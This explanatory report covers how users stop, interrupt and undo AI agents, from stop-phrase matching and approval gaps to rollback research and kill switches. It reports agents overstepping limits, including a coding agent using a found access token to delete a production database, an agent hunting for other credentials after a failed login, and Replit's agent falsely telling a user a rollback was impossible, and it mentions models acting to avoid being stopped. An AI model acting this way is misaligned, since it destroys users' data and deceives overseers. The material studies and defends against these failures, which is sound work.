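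OpenClaw's code suggests that the harness did not recognize Yue's messages as stop commands. This explanation is simpler than the one "ignored" implies, in which the model read her messages and disregarded them. According to *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases*, the harness had until then aborted a run only if the whole message was "/stop" or one of six words: stop, esc, abort, wait, exit or interrupt. None of Yue's messages matched. If her version had this list, which is likely but unconfirmed, the harness treated all her commands as ordinary conversation, and the single word "stop" would have aborted the run.

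The change added "stop openclaw" and "stop don't do anything" to the list. The release notes from OpenClaw (2026) also include "do not do that", so all three of Yue's commands now work. OpenClaw published the release on February 25, two days after Willison quoted her posts.

Requiring the whole message to match a stop phrase prevents needless stops, such as when a user writes "stop the newsletter from my old gym" and wants the agent to keep working. But a frightened person doesn't choose words from a list, just as a frightened robot programmer may either let go of a switch or clench it. OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run* currently lists 20 English phrases and no longer includes "wait". A stop button on the screen would avoid the need to guess which words mean stop.

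Even a recognized stop command could fail. Openclaw Newsletter (2026) describes a fix for a case where "/stop" did nothing during a long compaction. It also describes a fix for stop commands that arrived while the harness was still processing an attachment, and so failed to stop the run that was about to start.

### What each kind of stop leaves running

A user can stop an agent in four main ways, and some work can survive each of them:

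| Stop | What it acts on | What can carry on |
|---|---|---|
| Typing a message | The model, when it next reads its messages | The current tool call, and everything else if the model misunderstands |
| Canceling the run | The harness | Commands running in the background, and some sub-agents |
| Killing the process | The program on that computer | Jobs on other machines, and work that resumes when the program restarts |
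| Revoking credentials | The services that check them | The agent's loop, and requests the services have already accepted |

Suppose an agent is running a script that deletes 600 old files at five per second. It has also started a second agent, called a sub-agent, to email clients about the cleanup, and has scheduled the same cleanup for every Friday.

After 20 seconds the user types "leave the invoices alone". By default, OpenClaw passes such a message to the model "at the next model boundary", which here means after the script has finished and the other 500 files are gone. Under the "followup" setting, OpenClaw holds the message until the whole run has ended.

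Sending "/stop" acts on the harness instead. According to OpenClaw's *Sub-agent concurrency, recovery, and stopping*, "/stop" aborts the session's work, clears waiting messages, cancels active sub-agents and reports how many it stopped and how many it failed to stop. But commands that the agent deliberately started in the background keep running. OpenClaw tells users to end these by asking the agent to run a kill command, which works only if the model cooperates.

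In the coding agent Devin, pressing Escape interrupts the main agent, but the user cancels a sub-agent by selecting it in a separate panel, according to Devin's *Keyboard shortcuts*. According to Anthropic's *Manage multiple agents with agent view*, background sessions of Claude Code keep running without a terminal window attached. Closing the window therefore doesn't stop them.

Killing the process ends the loop whatever the model does, but the effect may not last. OpenClaw can resume unfinished sub-agents after a restart, even if someone killed the program abruptly, but it does not resume them after an explicit stop. In the example, a user who pulls the plug instead of sending "/stop" may find the client emails going out again the next morning. Resuming is the right response to a power cut, and the program cannot distinguish a power cut from a user pulling the plug on purpose.

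Scheduled jobs can survive in the same way. Willison quotes the rule for Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, that a task due while the app is closed runs automatically once the user reopens the app. Closing the app to prevent a cleanup scheduled for Friday therefore only delays the cleanup until the app is reopened.

Revoking the agent's email password prevents it from sending more messages, but the mail server will still deliver those it has already accepted. The agent may also treat the revoked password as an obstacle to get around. Anthropic describes an agent that failed to log in partway through a task and began searching the computer's settings for other credentials. A user should therefore both revoke access and cancel the run, since neither step is sufficient alone.

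### Cancellations and approvals that miss an action

Many companies build their agents on frameworks, which are ready-made harnesses with functions for approving, canceling and timing out. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested these functions in six popular open-source frameworks, including LangGraph and the OpenAI Agents SDK. The tests used small fixed programs in place of a model and logged when each action took effect.

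In all six frameworks, a tool call could take effect after the framework had reported the run as canceled, depending on how the programmer had written the tool. In three of them, one kind of tool stopped cleanly, but a tool doing the same job on a separate thread (a line of work that runs alongside others in a program) ran to the end, and the user sees "canceled" in either case.

Approval had a similar gap. Five of the six frameworks can ask a person to approve an action before it runs, and the sixth only lets people review it afterwards. But when a model requests several tool calls at once, the framework can hold one for approval and still run the others. For example, a model might request to close a customer's account and to email the customer that the account is closed. If the email goes out while the closure is awaiting approval, and the user then rejects the closure, the customer has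 already received a false message.

All five frameworks had this fault. To find its limits, Khan generated 1,000 random workflows in LangGraph. All 577 actions in the same step as the approval request ran during the pause, and none of the 694 later actions did. Answering faster would not have prevented this, because these actions finished before the framework could accept an answer.

How often the fault causes harm depends on the model. Khan ran four models on three tasks already known to provoke it, and an action escaped in 215 of 1,200 runs. The rate was 44% for GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and zero for a DeepSeek model. In customer-service tasks written by others, models mostly took consequential actions one at a time. Khan also found no public complaints from users about escaped actions. But when a task consisted of two independent actions, such as releasing new software and announcing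 it, GPT-4o requested both at once in all 500 runs.

Relying on models to act one step at a time is therefore risky, since the next model may behave differently. Khan's solution is a separate program, SoundGate, that every action must pass through and that holds all actions during a pause. In the same 1,200 runs, SoundGate let no action through during a pause and added about a millisecond to each action. It does not control any tool that a developer forgets to route through it.

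### Changing the task instead of ending it

Users often want to correct an agent and let it continue. The model has to process a message like "leave the invoices alone", because only the model can work out what the message means for the remaining steps. *When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on such messages with the InterruptBench benchmark.

The benchmark has 165 tasks on five websites, including a shop, a forum and a map. Each agent started with an incomplete or incorrect request. When it was about 60% of the way through, measured by the length of an earlier uninterrupted run, it received a message that set the request right. The results differed by the type of message:

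| Message | What it does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | Adds a missing requirement | Claude Opus 4.5 completed about 55% of tasks, and Mistral Large 3 under 25% |
| Revision | Corrects a mistake | Opus passed 50% within about 15 actions, while most models almost never succeeded without the correction |
| Retraction | Drops a requirement | Agents succeeded fairly often without the message, which mainly helped them finish sooner |

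In one task, an agent was comparing the walking and driving times to a university when the user added that the trip would start from Randyland, a museum. An agent can fail here by acknowledging the message but leaving the old starting point in the map's search form, then reporting the times for the wrong route.

Zou and colleagues also spread the missing details over up to three messages. Success generally rose with each message, as expected, since each supplied something the agent needed. Opus rose from 21% after one message to 42% after three. DeepSeek-V3.1 fell from 21.2% to 20.6% between the second and third messages, which Zou and colleagues interpret as a sign that later updates can interfere with earlier ones. But the difference is one task out of 165, which is too small to support that interpretation.

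These figures probably overstate how often a model fails to take in a correction. The agents in the comparison runs never received the message, so the results don't distinguish agents that mishandled it from agents that found the website too hard. The models also date from 2025, and newer ones are likely to do better. None of the messages was a plain order to stop.

### Output that arrives after the stop

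A cancellation also has to reach the computers that run the model. *Serving a Revisable World* (Zhang, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes 18 trials in which engineers at the chip company NVIDIA aborted requests in vLLM, a widely used program for running models. Across the trials, 170 tokens (words or parts of words) of the old answers still reached the recipient because they were already waiting in a queue. The paper also describes RETIRE, a system that prevents this. Tool calls are also model output, so without such protection a late tool call could in principle reach the harness after a stop.

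RETIRE gives each attempt at a task a version number. When the user changes the plan, it goes through five steps:

1. It raises the current version number. From then on, the server discards any output with an older number, including output already in the queue.
2. It halts the old attempt at the next safe point.
3. It works out which stored results are still valid, such as those from reading files that the new plan also needs.
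4. It starts the new attempt from those results.
5. It clears the rest of the old attempt out of memory in the background.

The old attempt loses its authority to publish output before cleanup begins, so it can do no harm through that channel however long the cleanup takes.

| Measurement | Ordinary abort | RETIRE |
|---|---|---|
| Ending the old attempt while it reads a long prompt | 3,213 ms | 129 ms |
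| Whole changeover in the same test | 14.6 s | 9.86 s |
| First token of the new answer, in a separate test | 1,127 ms | 951 ms |
| Obsolete tokens delivered during two minutes of frequent interruptions | 40,499 | 0 |

The last row shows results from replaying the timing of 24 real interruptions of coding agents, taken from the busiest two minutes of a month. Under ordinary aborts, old attempts piled up, and only three of the nine final requests produced an answer. With RETIRE, all nine were answered, with answers typically starting within about 0.4 seconds. The extra checks slow normal operation by about 1%.

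Saving three seconds on a single interruption is little compared with the minutes Yue spent typing. Zhang and colleagues at NVIDIA also leave external actions to the harness. RETIRE can suppress a command that the model is still writing, but it cannot stop a deletion script that is already running.

### Interventions short of a stop

Stopping is a blunt response to an agent that is mostly doing the right thing. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, proposes a supervising program with six milder options:

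| Intervention | What happens to the agent |
|---|---|
| Pause | It waits at its current step until a condition is met |
| Escalate | It waits while a person or another authority decides |
| Narrow | It continues with fewer permissions |
| Modify | It continues, but the supervisor rewrites the action first |
| Defer | It waits for a condition, and the supervisor reconsiders at a deadline |
| Rollback | It returns to a checkpoint, and the system compensates for what it has done since |

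For example, an agent about to send a customer's account number to an outside service could replace the number with a code and continue. Pausing and deferring overlap heavily. The list doesn't include plain refusal, which Tallam treats as a pause that never ends.

The name refers to one "plane" that makes decisions and four that enforce them through the network, identities, the computer the agent runs on and the data. The supervisor can step in when the agent forms a plan, looks up information, chooses a tool, fills in the details of a call, carries out the call or receives the result, and when the system seals its record of the action.

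In this scheme, the supervisor can block an action without affecting the outside world until the call is carried out. After that, it can only compensate for the action, and Tallam notes that an email cannot be unsent. The best time to intervene is during planning, before any step has taken effect, but most current harnesses offer little access to that stage because the plan may exist only as text that the model is about to generate.

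Every permission in the design also expires. An agent can pass on to a sub-agent only permissions it holds itself, and for no longer than its own will last. For example, permission to delete files might last ten minutes unless a controller renews it. If the owner loses track of the agent and the renewals stop, the agent loses the ability to delete files within ten minutes, without anyone having to find it. An expired permission works like a missed heartbeat on a drone and has the same drawback: a fault in the controller would also halt healthy agents.

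Tallam built and tested the part that makes the decisions, and each decision took a few millionths of a second. Nobody has yet shown that the whole design works with live agents, or how often its interventions would interfere with useful work.

### How people use prompts and interruptions

Users of Claude Code rely less on approving each action as they gain experience. Anthropic studied this in early 2026, and Blockchain News reports that new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in roughly 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes this increase as minor.

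The two trends are consistent, because a user who turns off the prompts can no longer reject an action in advance, so some interruptions probably replace rejections. Trust may not be the only reason users turn the prompts off. According to *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), as reposted by The Greek Courier, Claude Code asked about every action by default, so some users may have been adjusting it to their preferences. Interrupting has two weaknesses that prompts do not. It comes after the action has begun, and it requires someone to be watching.

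Approval prompts come early enough to stop an action, but people may not read them. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, one prompt asked the tester to approve a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command came early in a session, but only about 5% when it came after 50 or more prompts. Similarly, the Citigroup trader dismissed hundreds of warnings with one click.

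Anthropic compared the testers with auto mode, in which a second model checks each action and blocks dangerous ones. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers caught six that it missed, so adding this kind of human approval to the automatic check would have raised the total only to 943.

The company had an interest in this result, because it was making auto mode the default. The testers also had less to lose than developers working on their own code, because they were in a test environment. Anthropic's data from real use support the same conclusion, but less strongly. Among sessions that its safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users had generally chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

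Anthropic reports that auto mode did less well in an earlier test, missing 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses that staff examined, auto mode had identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as approved by the user. A request to clean up a proposed code change, for example, doesn't authorize overwriting the project's shared history. Anthropic concedes that switching to auto mode is arguably a step backward for someone who reviews every action carefully.

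Users of Claude Code reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval but only 3% of its requests for individual actions, which is the best evidence for keeping some approval prompts. Some of the rejections of plans surely reflect taste rather than danger, but they show that people read the plans. Plans come up rarely and describe the work in terms the user understands, whereas the fiftieth request to run a command is easy to approve without reading.

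It therefore makes sense to let an automatic check handle routine actions and have people review plans and the few irreversible actions. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. If auto mode blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, it brings in a person. If the agent is running with nobody to ask, the harness ends the process.

### Stops that don't need the model's consent

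*Safely Interruptible Agents*, a 2016 paper by Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong, warned that a system that learns from rewards may also learn from being interrupted. If a cleaning robot earns points for every room it finishes and its owner often switches it off in the kitchen, it may learn to avoid the kitchen or the owner. The paper showed that some learning methods are already free of this bias and that others need only a small change. Today's language models do most of their learning before anyone uses them, so the concern applies mainly to their training.

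In tests since then, language models have sometimes acted to avoid being stopped, so a stop should not depend on the model's cooperation. The harness should recognize the command and carry it out, and the agent should have no way to change the harness or renew its own credentials. A rule such as "ask before deleting" also belongs in the harness, where context compaction can't remove it.

This design is worth having even if every model is willing to stop. Nothing in Yue's account suggests that her agent resisted, and a lost instruction and a list of six words were probably enough to explain the failure. A cautious model is not a substitute for this design either, and Khan concludes that such caution "is not a stop primitive". In one of Khan's tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 looked up the relevant facts and then held back from the consequential action in 20 of 100 runs, but it went ahead in the other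 80.

Halting a run abruptly, without involving the model, can leave an action partly done that the model could have finished or cleaned up. The harness can reduce this risk by telling the model to finish its current step, then ending the run after, say, ten seconds even if the step is unfinished. Universal Robots' arms similarly back up their controlled stop with a timed power cut.

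## Undoing what a software agent has done, 2023 to 2026

In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. The deletion took about nine seconds, according to *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026). That was too little time for anyone to notice the fault and send a stop command, so the company could only try to recover its data.

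The agent, Cursor, was running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 model. It was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, when it hit a problem with its login credentials. Without being asked to delete anything, it decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's database. According to Railway's account, given by Abdelwahab in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, the agent found an access token on the user's computer and used it to send the deletion command directly to Railway's servers. The volume held the production database, which PocketOS's customers relied on. The agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked.

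When someone deleted a volume on Railway's website, the company kept the data for 48 hours in case they changed their mind. The command bypassed this protection because it went through an older programming interface, which deleted the volume immediately. PocketOS had created the token only to manage web addresses, according to Cyber Security News' *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026), but it gave access to the whole account. Railway offered narrower tokens, though Abdelwahab concedes that the broad kind was the easiest to create.

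### Data that only appeared lost

The backups seemed to have been lost along with the volume. PocketOS went back to a three-month-old copy and began reconstructing newer reservations from payment records, calendars and emails. Cyber Security News reported at the time that the work would take weeks.

Then Jeremy Crane, the founder of PocketOS, reached Railway's chief executive, and Railway restored the data within 30 minutes. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) describes the recovery as "apparently in full", and Abdelwahab writes that the customer has all its data back. The backups had only looked unavailable in the older interface. Abdelwahab adds that Railway keeps its own disaster backups at another site, which suggests but does not confirm that the company used those copies.

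The restore took half an hour, but more than a day passed before anyone established that it was possible.

Something similar had happened in July 2025 at Replit, a service whose agent builds apps from plain-language requests. The agent deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, a tech entrepreneur, after he had told it to make no changes. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025). In posts quoted in The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025), Lemkin wrote that the agent had told him a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. He tried a rollback anyway, and it worked. (Fortune writes that he recovered the data "manually", which may only mean that he started the rollback himself.)

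The Stack pointed out that Replit had already documented that a rollback covered database changes, so the agent's answer was wrong on a point that a user could have looked up. An agent's claim that damage is permanent is no better evidence than its claim to have repaired it. A user who believes a false claim of permanent damage may give up, or may save new data over a copy that was still recoverable. Lemkin told Fortune that he would now challenge such a claim.

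Antipov (2026) reports in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. It's my fault") that an agent running Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one, and that backups restored only part of the data.

### Reviewing an action after it has happened

Before these accidents, researchers had proposed building undo into agents. In 2024 Shishir Patil and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley described GoEX, a program that carries out the actions a language model requests. They argued that people often find it easier to judge the result of an action than the command in advance. For example, someone who can't read database commands can still see that the customer list is empty.

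GoEX let an agent's action go ahead and then let the user keep or undo it. For files and databases, it could undo changes using saved versions and transactions. For online services, it could have the model write a command to reverse the action, although a model that is wrong about how the service works may also get the reversal wrong. Where an action could not be undone, as with a sent message, GoEX was meant to limit the possible damage by restricting what the agent could do.

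Later work developed both parts of this proposal. Companies added checkpoints to their coding agents, and researchers built systems that restore both an agent and its files to an earlier state. Other researchers asked which actions an agent can undo.

### Four classes of action

*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) studies what happens when a user changes a request while the agent is working on it. It separates the agent's context (the text the model works from) from the state of the world. The harness can always cut the context back to an earlier point, but the world is harder to restore. Removing the line "email sent" from the context doesn't unsend the email, and it leaves the agent with no record of having sent it.

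Zhai and colleagues sort actions into four classes by their effect on the world:

| Class | Definition | Example | Cost if the new request conflicts with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idempotent | Changes nothing in the world | Reading a file | None |
| Reversible | Another action restores the earlier state exactly | Creating a file, which the agent can delete | Usually small |
| Compensable | No exact reversal exists, but a further action makes the result acceptable | Booking a ticket, which the agent can cancel for a fee | Always some cost |
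| Irreversible | No compensation exists, or it costs too much | Deleting the only copy of some data | The agent cannot fully meet the new request |

Their use of "idempotent" is narrower than its use in databases, where the term also covers repeatable actions that change the world, such as setting an account balance to $500.

The last column gives their cost result, which is that once an agent has taken a compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new request, a better model or planning method cannot avoid the cost. The proof follows directly from the definitions, so it adds little to them. But the result draws attention to the people who build the tools, who can add cancellation functions, make actions reversible by default, or move irreversible steps to the end.

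Zhai and colleagues also define a reversibility ratio for each task:

reversibility ratio = (idempotent tools + reversible tools) / all tools available for the task

If an agent can read files, create files, book rooms and send emails, two of its four tools are idempotent or reversible, so the ratio is 0.5. Zhai and colleagues infer that in a run of n steps, at least (1 − ratio) × n actions will, on average, have an unavoidable cost, which would be 25 actions in a run of 50 steps. This holds only if the agent uses its tools about equally often, but a real agent might read files 49 times and send one email. The ratio also gives a tool that sends a greeting the same weight as one that wipes a database.

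### Where to roll back to

When a new request arrives, the agent has to decide how much of its work to undo. Zhai and colleagues add up two costs:

adaptation cost = cost of compensation + cost of the work discarded

Going further back increases both, so the agent should go back no further than it has to. Under the paper's earliest-conflict rule, the agent finds the first compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new request and returns to the point just before it. It undoes everything from there on, as far as it can, and then makes a new plan.

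Suppose an agent is organizing a workshop for Thursday. It has taken five steps when the user writes "make it Friday":

| Step | Class | What the rule requires | Money lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Read the team's calendars | Idempotent | Keep | $0 |
| 2. Create a folder for the slides | Reversible | Keep | $0 |
| 3. Book a room for Thursday | Compensable | Cancel for a fee | $30 |
| 4. Order name badges with no date on them | Compensable | Cancel for a fee and order again | $10 |
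| 5. Pay a speaker a nonrefundable fee for Thursday | Irreversible | Nothing can recover the fee | $300 |

The earliest conflict is the room, so the agent keeps steps 1 and 2 and loses $340. A full restart would lose the same money and also repeat those two steps. The rule discards the badges only because they came after the room. They would have been fine on Friday, so an agent that checked each later step separately would have saved $10. If the agent had waited to pay the speaker's fee until the user had confirmed the date, it would have saved $300.

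The published algorithm undoes the discarded steps from first to last, whereas a saga compensates for steps in reverse order, which is safer when later steps depend on earlier ones.

### Testing the rule

Zhai and colleagues tested the rule in 1,008 runs with DeepSeek-V3, a language model made in China. The agent planned an event, arranged a trip or published a report, in tasks of 12 to 15 steps. Partway through, it received a revision that contradicted something it had already done. A separate model scored each result from 1 to 5.

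| Response to the revision | Quality | Steps discarded | Undo actions | Tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None needed, because the agent knew the final request from the start | 3.79 | 0 | 0 | 77,100 |
| Undo everything and restart | 3.17 | 11.41 | 3.44 | 116,600 |
| Follow the earliest-conflict rule | 3.07 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 136,800 |
| Continue with the new request, undoing nothing | 2.78 | 0 | 0 | 137,000 |
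| Ignore the revision | 1.99 | 0 | 0 | 110,000 |

The difference in quality between the rule and a full restart was too small to distinguish from chance, though a restart could still be better by about a quarter of a point. A restart discarded 14.6 times as many steps as the rule and needed more than four times as many undo actions. The number of undo actions matters more outside a simulation, where each one may involve a fee or an apology. However, the rule used 17% more tokens than restarting.

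The timing of the revisions probably favored the rule. The rule discarded less than one step per run on average, so the conflicting action must usually have been one of the agent's most recent. A user who noticed the problem ten steps later would lose more work. When the user only added a requirement, undoing nothing worked just as well.

The experiment used simulated tools, each labeled with its correct class. Real tools don't have such reliable labels. Railway's website allowed a volume deletion to be reversed for 48 hours, but its older interface deleted volumes immediately, so the same deletion belonged in different classes depending on which interface was used. The PocketOS agent also misjudged what its command would affect. The rule would not have helped it, because the rule depends on accurate labels.

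### What checkpoints save

Several coding products can now return a project to an earlier state. They differ in how much of the agent's work they record.

Claude Code records changes that the agent makes with its file-editing tools. Anthropic's *Rewind file changes with checkpointing* states that this record does not include changes made by shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer directly. An editing tool specifies the file it is about to change, so Claude Code can save a copy first, whereas a single shell command can alter thousands of files without listing them. But agents use shell commands constantly, and a user who clicks "rewind" may reasonably expect it to undo every change.

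Replit saves more. According to Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks*, each checkpoint includes the project's files, settings, conversation and database. By default, though, a rollback leaves the database unchanged:

| What the agent changed | Claude Code's rewind | Replit's rollback |
|---|---|---|
| A file, with an editing tool | Restores it | Restores it |
| A project file, with a shell command | Does not restore it | Restores it |
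| The development database | Does not restore it | Restores it if the user selects that option |
| The production database | Does not restore it | Requires a separate procedure |
| Another company's system, such as by sending a payment | Cannot undo it | Cannot undo it |

Neon, a database company that works with Replit, argues that code and data should be restored together. An agent often changes the structure of a database to suit new code, and the old code may fail on the new structure if it is restored alone. Knight Capital made a related mistake when it restored old code while incoming orders still carried a flag meant for the new code.

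Keeping the two separate makes sense for a production database. If an agent corrupts an online shop's prices at noon and the owner waits until 4 p.m. to restore the database to its state just before then, the restore also erases the afternoon's orders, because nothing replays them the way Brown and Patterson's email system replayed messages.

The owner also has limited time to notice a mistake. Replit's *Data recovery* gives customers on its Core plan seven days of history for a production database, so they cannot use that history to undo a mistake they notice eight days later.

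Replit users can preview an old checkpoint before rolling back to it. According to Neon, Replit creates a temporary branch of the database as it was at that checkpoint and runs the old code on it. Nothing the user does in the preview affects the production database. Users can also roll forward again if they have gone back too far.

### Rewinding the agent and its files together

Undo can also help an agent finish a task after it has damaged its own work. In *AgentRewind*, Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a system that saves the agent's context and working files each time the model makes a decision. When the agent judges that it is stuck, it chooses an earlier checkpoint and writes a note on what it has learned. The system then restores the files and context to that checkpoint and adds the note to the context.

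In one test, an agent had to repair a program for reading astronomical images and then catalog a set of files. Six of the files were deliberately broken and had to stay unchanged. The agent ran the cataloging program with the wrong setting, which overwrote all six with working images. An agent without rewind created new broken files, but failed the task because they did not match the originals. Another agent, which restarted from the beginning after each failure, recovered the files every time but lost its repairs, and failed after 26 restarts. With AgentRewind, the agent returned to the moment before it ran the cataloging program, kept its repairs and passed every check.

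Zhuang and colleagues tested the system on 82 engineering tasks, each with a hidden list of requirements. After each attempt, the agent learned only the first requirement it had not met. A run ended when the agent failed the same requirement five times in a row. The results with GPT-5.4 show how much each part of the system contributed:

| Version | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No rewinding | 62.2% |
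| Full AgentRewind | 87.8% |
| Context and note, but files not restored | 43.9% |
| Files and note, but context not cut back | 65.9% |
| Files and context, but no note | 51.2% |

Two of the partial versions did worse than no rewinding. If the system rewinds the context but not the files, the agent works from an outdated description of the files. If it restores both but leaves out the note, the agent has no record of why it failed and may try the same thing again. A product that offers only part of this undo could therefore leave its agent worse off than having no undo.

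Zhuang and colleagues also took 50 runs that had failed and gave the agent another chance from the same point. It recovered in 30% of them with AgentRewind and in 8% without it.

The large gain may partly reflect the choice of tasks. The team built the benchmark itself, and many of the tasks involve operations that the usual tools can't undo. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, an existing benchmark, AgentRewind raised the success rate by only 4.4 percentage points, from 78.7% to 83.1%. The agents also received reliable feedback when they had failed, which a real user may not be able to give. The system restores only files in the agent's workspace. It cannot undo network requests, although it avoids resending earlier ones when it returns to a checkpoint.

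### Deciding when to rewind and what to remember

An agent that keeps its notes after a rollback can be misled by them. For example, an agent in a simulated house might find a key in a drawer, pick it up, and then roll back to before it opened the drawer. A note that the key is in the drawer would still be true and useful, but a note that the agent has the key would now be false.

*Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that stores facts about the environment, a history of past attempts and the reason for the last failure, but excludes claims about the agent's current situation. A reviewer, which is another call to the same model, helps decide when to roll back. It checks progress when the agent asks for help and at intervals that shorten when the run seems to be going badly. If the reviewer decides to roll back, the system picks the latest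 checkpoint that seems free of the problem.

Yu and colleagues compared this method with five others, using three models on household tasks, science experiments and general research questions. It had the highest average success rate with every model, 3.0 to 6.6 percentage points above the next best method.

They then tested versions of the system with parts removed on the science experiments, using DeepSeek-V3. An agent with no recovery method succeeded in 67.9% of tasks. Rollback alone raised this to 69.4%, reflection alone to 70.5%, and both together to 76.8%. The combined gain of nearly nine points is about twice the sum of the separate gains, which fits the AgentRewind results.

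Rolling back too readily can also do harm, because every rollback discards some good work. In the same experiments, GA-Rollback, a method from 2025, rolled back about three times per task and succeeded in only 53.5% of tasks, well below the rate for the agent that never rolled back. The new system averaged less than one rollback per task.

### Effects outside the agent's reach

These systems can undo an agent's actions because they control everything they need to restore. An agent that pays suppliers or writes to customers acts on systems that belong to other people, and far fewer researchers have studied how to undo those actions.

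In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) surveyed 435 works related to agents that keep memories, permissions or unfinished tasks between sessions. Of these, 269 dealt with retrieving stored information and only 27, about 6%, offered any form of rollback, the rarest capability they counted. Those 27 include systems that only correct the agent's own memory. Ding and colleagues call undoing an effect on the outside world, such as a payment, "rarer still", but give no separate figure. Their collection is incomplete and covers research rather than products, so the share of agents in use that can undo an outside effect is unknown.

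Recovery also requires records that many agents don't keep. Suppose an agent stores the wrong bank account for a supplier in January, and someone discovers the error in June. If the agent recorded which stored facts led to each payment, the company can list the affected payments and ask for the money back. Otherwise someone has to check every payment. Ding and colleagues point out that the agent has to record this link when it acts, because nobody can reliably reconstruct it later.

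### Preparing for mistakes that undo can't fix

When an action cannot be reliably undone, a designer can delay the point at which it becomes permanent or keep the agent from reaching that point. Railway did both after the PocketOS deletion.

Delayed deletion hides the data immediately but erases it only after a waiting period. Abdelwahab writes that Railway now also applies its 48-hour delay to deletions made through the programming interface, and delays the deletion of backups. In Zhai and colleagues' terms, this makes an irreversible action reversible for two days. That is too short if an agent deletes a volume at 6 p.m. on a Friday and nobody notices until Monday morning. A longer delay uses more storage and keeps data that a customer may have a legal duty to erase.

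The delay also protects only against the deletion of volumes. Some time after the PocketOS case, a Railway customer, docrocket-mad, asked for help in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup* after losing a business's bookings and financial records. A command inside the database had erased its contents but left the volume that held it intact. The customer was told that Railway's safeguards covered the deletion of volumes, and that Railway could not reverse individual database commands unless the customer had made backups. The customer had to try to reconstruct the data from the database's write-ahead log.

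In staging, an agent works on a copy of the real system or proposes changes instead of making them directly. Railway can collect an agent's changes and list them for the user before any take effect. In response to Lemkin's case, Replit's chief executive announced automatic separation of development and production databases and a mode in which the agent can only plan. The PocketOS agent was already working in a staging environment, but it was able to delete the production data because a single token worked in both places. An agent confined to staging should have no production credentials, including any it could find in a file.

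The harness can also hold outgoing messages until the task is finished, as databases do with output that a rollback might contradict. In the workshop example, the invitations would still have been in the outbox when the user changed the day, so they would have needed only a new date. The harness could still send questions that the agent needs answered, such as a request for a supplier's price, and hold only the announcements.

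Crane wants destructive commands to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself, such as a text message to the owner's phone. He also suggests asking the user to type the volume's name, which would stop a careless person but not an agent, since the agent can type the name too. An agent without access to the phone would find a text message much harder to answer. Like other approval requests, these confirmations are best kept for the few actions that can't be undone.

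Backups are the last protection, and they need separate credentials, because an agent that can delete both the data and the backups can destroy them in a single mistake. It is safest to let the agent's account add new backups but not change or delete old ones. This would also protect data outside databases. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent that had access to a production server and wiped a finished season, along with months of work. A copy on a system the agent could not log in to would have survived.

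## Shutting down a whole AI model or service, 2024 to 2026

Canceling one agent's run is enough if the fault is in that agent's instructions or harness. A fault in the model may affect every agent that uses it, because a developer serves identical copies to all its customers. Stopping all those agents requires shutting off the model, or the computers and networks it depends on.

### Where a shutdown can act

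Feldgoise and colleagues, writing for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, sort kill switches by the level at which they act. Each level has an "intervention owner", whoever has the technical means to carry out a shutdown there. This may not be the company that developed the model. Typical arrangements are:

| Level | Who usually controls it | A narrow action | A broad action |
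|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and data centers | The data center's operator | Disconnect one chip | Disconnect the whole center |
| Networks | Internet and cloud companies | Block one address for a while | Cut the connections between many addresses |
| Access to the model | The developer, or a company that resells access | Suspend one account | Disable the model for everyone |
| The agent's software | The company running the agent | Cancel one run | Block the harness entirely |

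Broad actions do more collateral damage because customers share equipment. If a data center serves 1,000 companies and one of them has a faulty agent, cutting the power also interrupts the other 999. But a narrow action works only if somebody knows which chip, address or account to block.

Some measures fall between disconnecting one chip and disconnecting a building. For example, *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists limits on the connections between chips. The largest models run on many chips at once, so these limits should hamper them more than smaller jobs in the same building.

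### A faulty agent at one company

Suppose a wholesaler has 30 agents that order stock and 200 that answer customers, all using the same commercial model. A supplier reports receiving the same order 12 times. Feldgoise and colleagues suggest asking where an incident comes from, which action would halt it with the least disruption, who controls that action, and how to verify the result.

According to the wholesaler's records, the duplicates came from its ordering agents and began after a software update on Saturday night, so the harness is the likely source. If the orders had come from an unfamiliar address, a thief might have been using the wholesaler's password, and canceling the agents would not have stopped the orders.

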